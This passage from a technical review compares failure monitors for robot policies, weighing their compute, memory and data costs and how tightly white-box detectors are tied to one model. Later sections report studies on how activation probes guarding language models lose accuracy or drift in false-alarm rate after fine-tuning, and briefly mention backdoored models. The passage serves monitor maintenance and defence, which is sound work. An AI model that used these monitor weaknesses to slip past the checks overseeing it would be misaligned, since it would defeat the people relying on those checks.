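Two of the earlier studies added access in steps. Adding the hidden state did not improve Advani and colleagues' monitor of the driving network VAD, but it raised the score of Zhu and colleagues' classifier for OpenVLA by about six points. This may be because VAD outputs a path covering three seconds, while OpenVLA outputs only a single action. If so, internal access helps most when the outputs reveal little about what the robot is about to do.

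### Four kinds of cost

"Efficiency" covers at least four costs, and a monitor can be cheap in one and expensive in another.

| Monitor | Time | Memory | Recorded failures | What the developer must obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superialist, drone | A small network, every 2.5 s | A few small layers | None | Planned headings, calm flights with known obstacles |
| SelfOracle, car | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB, probably inflated | None | Training images |
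| Five-network ensemble, car | 2.5 ms | About 24 MB of weights | None | Training images, five rounds of training |
| ThirdEye, car | About 260 ms | 7.3 GB | None | The network's weights, ordinary drives |
| SAFE's MLP, arm | Under 1 ms | About 4 MB of weights for OpenVLA | Yes | Hidden states |
| ActProbe, arm | About 3 ms | 0.09 MB | Yes | Whole action chunks, task descriptions |
| STAC with 10 samples, arm | 52% to 121% of the policy's own time | Nine extra chunks | None | Repeated queries |
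| VLA-FAIL, arm | 1 to 3 ms | 0.1% to 0.4% of the policy's | None | Hidden states, fine-tuning data |
| MIND, arm | One large layer per token | About 0.3 GB for OpenVLA | Yes | Hidden states, labels for concepts and task stages |
| Motion model with 64 escape directions, drone | 23 ms | A motion model | None | Vehicle dynamics, obstacle positions |

The times come from different machines, so small differences mean nothing. (The memory figures for SAFE and MIND assume four bytes per weight, with about one million weights in SAFE's MLP and 67 million in MIND's encoder.)

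White-box monitors are among both the fastest and the slowest in the table, because the time depends mainly on how much extra network computation a monitor needs. SAFE is fast because it takes a vector that the policy has already computed with billions of weights and puts it through only about a million more. ThirdEye is slow because it computes gradients for 20 noisy copies of every image. In the test by Grewal and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128.

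Black-box access can make a monitor slower. Bhardwaj and colleagues' black-box readout, for example, has to run a second large network to extract features much like those the policy has already computed.

Memory rarely determines which predictor to use on a robot that already runs a VLA onboard. It matters more on a small drone, where even MIND's encoder might not fit.

Whether a method needs recorded failures does not depend on its level of access either. SAFE and ActProbe need them, while VLA-FAIL and STAC do not. Collecting failures takes more attempts as the policy improves. At π0's success rate of 85.2%, an engineer needs about 200 attempts to record 30 failures. Gu and colleagues left out one simulated task because the policy succeeded in 98% of attempts. At that rate, recording 30 failures would take about 1,500 attempts. A simulator can run those overnight, but on a real arm someone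 has to reset the scene each time.

Engineering work is what most clearly increases with deeper access. For a hand-written planner like PX4-Avoidance, reading a cost margin would take almost no computing, because the path search has already calculated the costs. But an engineer would have to find the right variable in the code, send its value to the monitor without delaying the planner, and check after each update that the variable still means the same thing.

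## Why a white-box detector is tied to one system, and how tightly

Engineers face this work again whenever they change the planner, which is why Khatiri and colleagues expect a white-box monitor to be bound to one use case. Their claim rests on an argument along these lines:

- A white-box detector reads variables that belong to one implementation.
- Another implementation lacks those variables or gives them a different meaning.
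- An engineer therefore has to rebuild or refit the detector for each implementation.

The argument is strong when a neural network replaces a hand-written planner, because most of the variables disappear. It is weaker when a developer updates a neural network, because the variables remain and often keep much of their meaning. The work required also differs greatly. Rebuilding a detector means writing new code inside the new planner, whereas refitting SAFE's small network takes less than a minute once an engineer has the rollouts.

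### What a probe could read inside PX4's planner

PX4 supplies three planners in PX4-Avoidance. The most developed, the local planner, uses an algorithm called 3DVFH*. A reply in the PX4 forum thread *Algorithm behind PX4 avoidance library* describes the algorithm as roughly a combination of two published methods, 3DVFH and VFH*, with changes to suit real flights.

The algorithm sorts the points from the depth camera into a grid of directions around the drone, called a histogram. Each cell records the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction, if there is one. A second histogram stores points from the last few time steps along with their age, and the planner merges the two. It then grows a search tree from the drone's position, repeatedly extending the best-scoring branch until a branch reaches the area around the goal or the tree reaches its maximum size. The best branch becomes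 the planned path.

A branch is cheap if it leads towards the goal, keeps to the drone's present course and stays clear of obstacles. For a drone with velocity $v$ and a candidate direction $\hat p$ (an arrow of length one), the cost of changing course is

$$c_{\text{course}} = k_1\,(\lVert v\rVert - \hat p\cdot v)$$

If the nearest obstacle in that direction is $d$ metres away, the obstacle cost is

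$$c_{\text{obstacle}} = 5000\left(1+\frac{k_2-d}{\sqrt{1+(k_2-d)^2}}\right)$$

The default settings are $k_1 = 6000$ and $k_2 = 8.5$ metres. At 3 metres per second, the penalty is zero for flying straight on, about 1,090 for a turn of 20° and about 4,210 for a turn of 40°. An obstacle 12 metres away adds about 190, and one 3 metres away adds about 9,920.

A white-box monitor could compare these totals. Suppose the lowest total is 4,300 for routes to the left of a box and 4,400 for routes to the right. A slightly different camera image could reverse the order and send the drone to the other side. The monitor could raise an alarm because of the small margin before the drone's heading swings, whereas Superialist can raise one only once it swings.

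The margin depends on the planner's settings as well as its code. If an engineer lowers $k_2$ from 8.5 to 7, the planner's cost for an obstacle 8 metres away drops from about 7,240 to 1,460. Changing this one setting could therefore make the monitor's alarm level wrong.

### When a neural network takes over

Now suppose the engineer replaces 3DVFH* with a neural network that turns depth images into waypoints.

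| Variable | In 3DVFH* | In the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle distance in each direction | Stored in the histogram | No such variable, though the hidden state may encode it |
| Age of remembered points | Stored in the second histogram | None, unless the network has a memory |
| Cost of each direction | Computed during the search | None |
| Margin between the two best routes | The difference between two costs | None, unless the network scores several routes |
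| Size of the search tree | The number of branches tried | None |
| Planned waypoints | Sent to the autopilot | Sent to the autopilot |

Only the last row still applies unchanged. The engineer could train a new probe to recover obstacle distances from the network's hidden state, much as ProbeAct recovers object positions from a VLA. It would serve the same purpose as the old probe, and training it would require labelled distances. A network that outputs a single path has no rejected routes whose costs a monitor could compare.

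Even within PX4-Avoidance, the planners do not all have the same variables. The global planner searches a three-dimensional map of occupied space, so it has no histogram of directions, but its graph search still compares paths. A monitor of cost margins might therefore work there in principle, once an engineer had found the costs in the new code and chosen a new alarm level. The third planner looks for flat ground to land on. It records the average height of the terrain in each grid square and how much the height varies, so it has nothing comparable to a choice between routes.

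### Four separate ties

"Tied to one system" can mean at least four things, and a different change breaks each tie.

| What the detector is tied to | A change that breaks the tie | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The software interface | A new planner lacks the variable or stores it elsewhere | Write new code |
| The learned representation | The developer fine-tunes or replaces the policy | Realign or refit the detector's weights |
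| The task | The robot gets a job that fails in unfamiliar ways | Record rollouts of the new job |
| The alarm threshold | All scores drift up or down | Reset the threshold on new successes |

A monitor of a hand-written planner's cost margins is not tied to a learned representation, because the planner has none. A detector on a generalist policy, such as the one in *SAFE*, can be much less tied to the task, but it remains tied to the policy whose hidden states it reads. It is therefore misleading to say that the detector is tied to a "use case". If one policy does all the work in a kitchen, the operator may not mind that the detector fits no other policy.

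In their survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, Liang and colleagues write that monitors inside a policy "must be refit per policy", while external monitors apply across policies. They don't test this claim. Their experiments score videos of robots, which contain no hidden states.

There are good reasons to believe that a white-box detector is tied to one system. A detector for OpenVLA has one weight for each of 4,096 coordinates, so it cannot accept a hidden state of another length. Even if two policies had hidden states of the same length, they would have learned to use the coordinates differently. Grant and colleagues studied VLAs with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and caution that each finding is specific to the model they tested. Jin and colleagues found that the places where an edit to the hidden state changes behaviour depend on the policy's architecture and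 do not transfer directly.

A method can carry over to another policy even when its fitted weights do not. Ahmed and colleagues used MIND on three policies with the same rule to name features, but they had to choose layers and fit new autoencoders for each. They read layer 20 of OpenVLA, layer 22 of the part of LingBot-VLA that produces actions, and layers 7, 11 and 15 in both parts of π0.5. Feature names do not transfer safely either, since forcing on the feature named for a movement pushed OpenVLA's arm in that direction and π0.5's arm in the opposite one.

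Refitting can change a monitor even if the policy stays the same. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to OpenVLA from different random starting points, and the two shared only 81% to 83% of their named features. An operator used to one set of explanations might find some missing after a refit.

### What happens to a probe when the model changes

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have frozen a white-box monitor of a robot policy, updated the policy, and measured how much worse the monitor became. Researchers have run this experiment on language models. Their monitors are mostly linear probes, which compute a score from a hidden state $x$ as

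$$s = w\cdot x + b$$

with weights $w$ and an offset $b$ learned from labelled examples. SAFE's MLP is more complex, but it too learns weights for the coordinates of one model's hidden state.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes unchanged. The updates included quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits; LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which does this on a quantized model.

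| Update | Median change in ROC-AUC | Probes that lost 5 points or more | Probes that fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.2 to −0.6 points | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 points | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |

A robotics laboratory that compresses a VLA to fit a smaller computer might therefore be able to keep its probe, but one that fine-tunes the VLA on new demonstrations should check it. The loss also depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 5 points, compared with only 8% of the probes that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes. It is unknown where a probe for robot failures would fall in this range.

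The information usually survived the update. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly changed the direction in which the hidden state encoded the property. Duan could often repair the old probe without labels. The repair runs the same inputs through the old and the new model, learns a map $A$ that turns each new hidden state $x'$ into something close to the old one, and applies the old probe to the result:

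$$s = w\cdot (A x') + b$$

This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. For a robot, such a map would require recorded images and instructions but no recorded failures.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much less damage. The study used four base models and two successors of each, one that the base model's developer had trained to follow instructions and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. When a probe for unsafe prompts was trained on a base model and applied unchanged to its successors, its ROC-AUC changed by between −1.1 and +2.7 points. On a second set of prompts, not used to train the probes, the change was between −1.5 and +5.3 points.

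Yet the successors had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°. A simple model shows why this need not matter much. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $z$ standard deviations apart. If the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps only the share $\cos\theta$ of that distance, and

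$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With $z = 3$, ROC-AUC is 98.3% without rotation, 95.9% at 35°, 85.6% at 60° and 50% at 90°. The real probes did slightly better than this model suggests. On the models trained on written reasoning, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

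The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. Tsatsos also chose the layer that separated the prompts best, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers, some of which may encode a property less robustly. So a probe can still work after fine-tuning, but an engineer can't assume that another probe will because one did.

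Both studies moved probes between versions of the same model. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with hidden triggers, in which a direction found in one model also worked in others built on the same base model, but not in those built on a different one. If the same is true of robot policies, a probe for π0.5 has a reasonable chance of working on a laboratory's fine-tuned version of π0.5 and very little chance of working on OpenVLA.

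### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A probe can keep its ROC-AUC after an update and still become unusable. Suppose the scores of successful rollouts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so 1% of them trigger a false alarm. An update then raises the scores of both successes and failures by 1.3 of those standard deviations. ROC-AUC does not change because the scores stay in the same order, but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 15%.

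In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes on language models to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept each probe and its threshold fixed while switching the model to another public version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. ROC-AUC moved by no more than 0.58 points in any of their 18 main tests, so an engineer who checked only ROC-AUC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

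The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests. It at least doubled in two of the other nine and fell by half or more in one. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference to the kind of update, because the two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts.

Resetting the threshold solved the problem with little effort. Shire and Kim scored harmless prompts with the updated model and chose a new threshold from those scores, which returned the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine tests. Mapping the new hidden states onto the old ones was less reliable. With one kind of map, the rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried, although the ranking was still good. They also point out that Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost ROC-AUC or lifts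 it above 70%, and neither condition involves the threshold. An engineer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold too.

Recalibrating a detector after an update is harder for robots than for language models. An engineer can run an updated language model on the same stored prompts, but a robot's stored rollouts contain only the images that the old policy's movements produced. The updated policy moves the arm differently and so receives different images. The engineer would therefore need new successful rollouts after each update, at least 19 for a conformal threshold with a 5% false-alarm limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. This is still far less work than collecting hundreds of failures.

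### Black-box detectors have ties of their own

Superialist depends on an interface that PX4 has abandoned. PX4 now recommends a library that lets developers replace whole flight modes using ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. According to a reply in the discussion that Sayan started, obstacle avoidance would now run as such a flight mode on a separate computer, but PX4 has no example of one. Developers may therefore send their commands in different forms, and a black-box monitor would need an adapter for each form.

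Even the old interface guaranteed only that messages had the same format. According to PX4, a drone on a mission flies at about 3 metres per second with the local planner but at 1 to 1.5 with the global one. Superialist's 5-second window would therefore cover about 15 metres of flight with the local planner and 5 to 7.5 metres with the global one. The monitor would need no new code to run after a change of planner, but ordinary turns would probably look different, so it might need retraining on calm flights. On a drone with cameras on several sides, the heading might not show hesitation at all.

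The action statistics in ActProbe depend on the robot's control rate. The table illustrates this for an arm that slides over a tabletop at 10 centimetres per second and receives each action as a two-coordinate movement. It lists the magnitude of a chunk (ACM) during steady movement and the inconsistency between chunks (TCE) when the arm suddenly reverses.

| | 10 actions per second, chunks of 4 | 20 actions per second, chunks of 4 | 20 actions per second, chunks of 8 |
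|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each step | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| ACM, steady movement | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TCE, sudden reversal | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arm moves identically in all three columns. A detector trained on the first column would register the reversal in the second as a much smaller inconsistency. An engineer could correct this by restandardising both signals with data from the new set-up. ActProbe also receives elapsed time as a share of the time limit, so a longer limit makes the same moment look earlier in the task.

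These ties are generally looser than those of a white-box detector. Huang and colleagues could run a probe trained on GR00T directly on π0.5, where it predicted failures slightly better than chance. Monitors based on a motion model are even less tied to the planner, but they are tied to the vehicle. A black-box monitor is not tied to the policy's internal representation, but it keeps the other three ties in some form.

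### Policies that reveal no internals

A company that receives only actions from a closed-source policy has no hidden states to refit a detector on. The vendor may also change the policy without notice, like the unscheduled model releases that Shire and Kim consider. The company might then see more false alarms from its black-box monitor and not know why.

The vendor could instead fit a white-box detector to every release and send the detector's failure score with the actions. The company could then set the threshold on its own successful rollouts without ever seeing a hidden state. It would have to trust the vendor to refit the detector for each release and to announce the release so that the company could reset the threshold.
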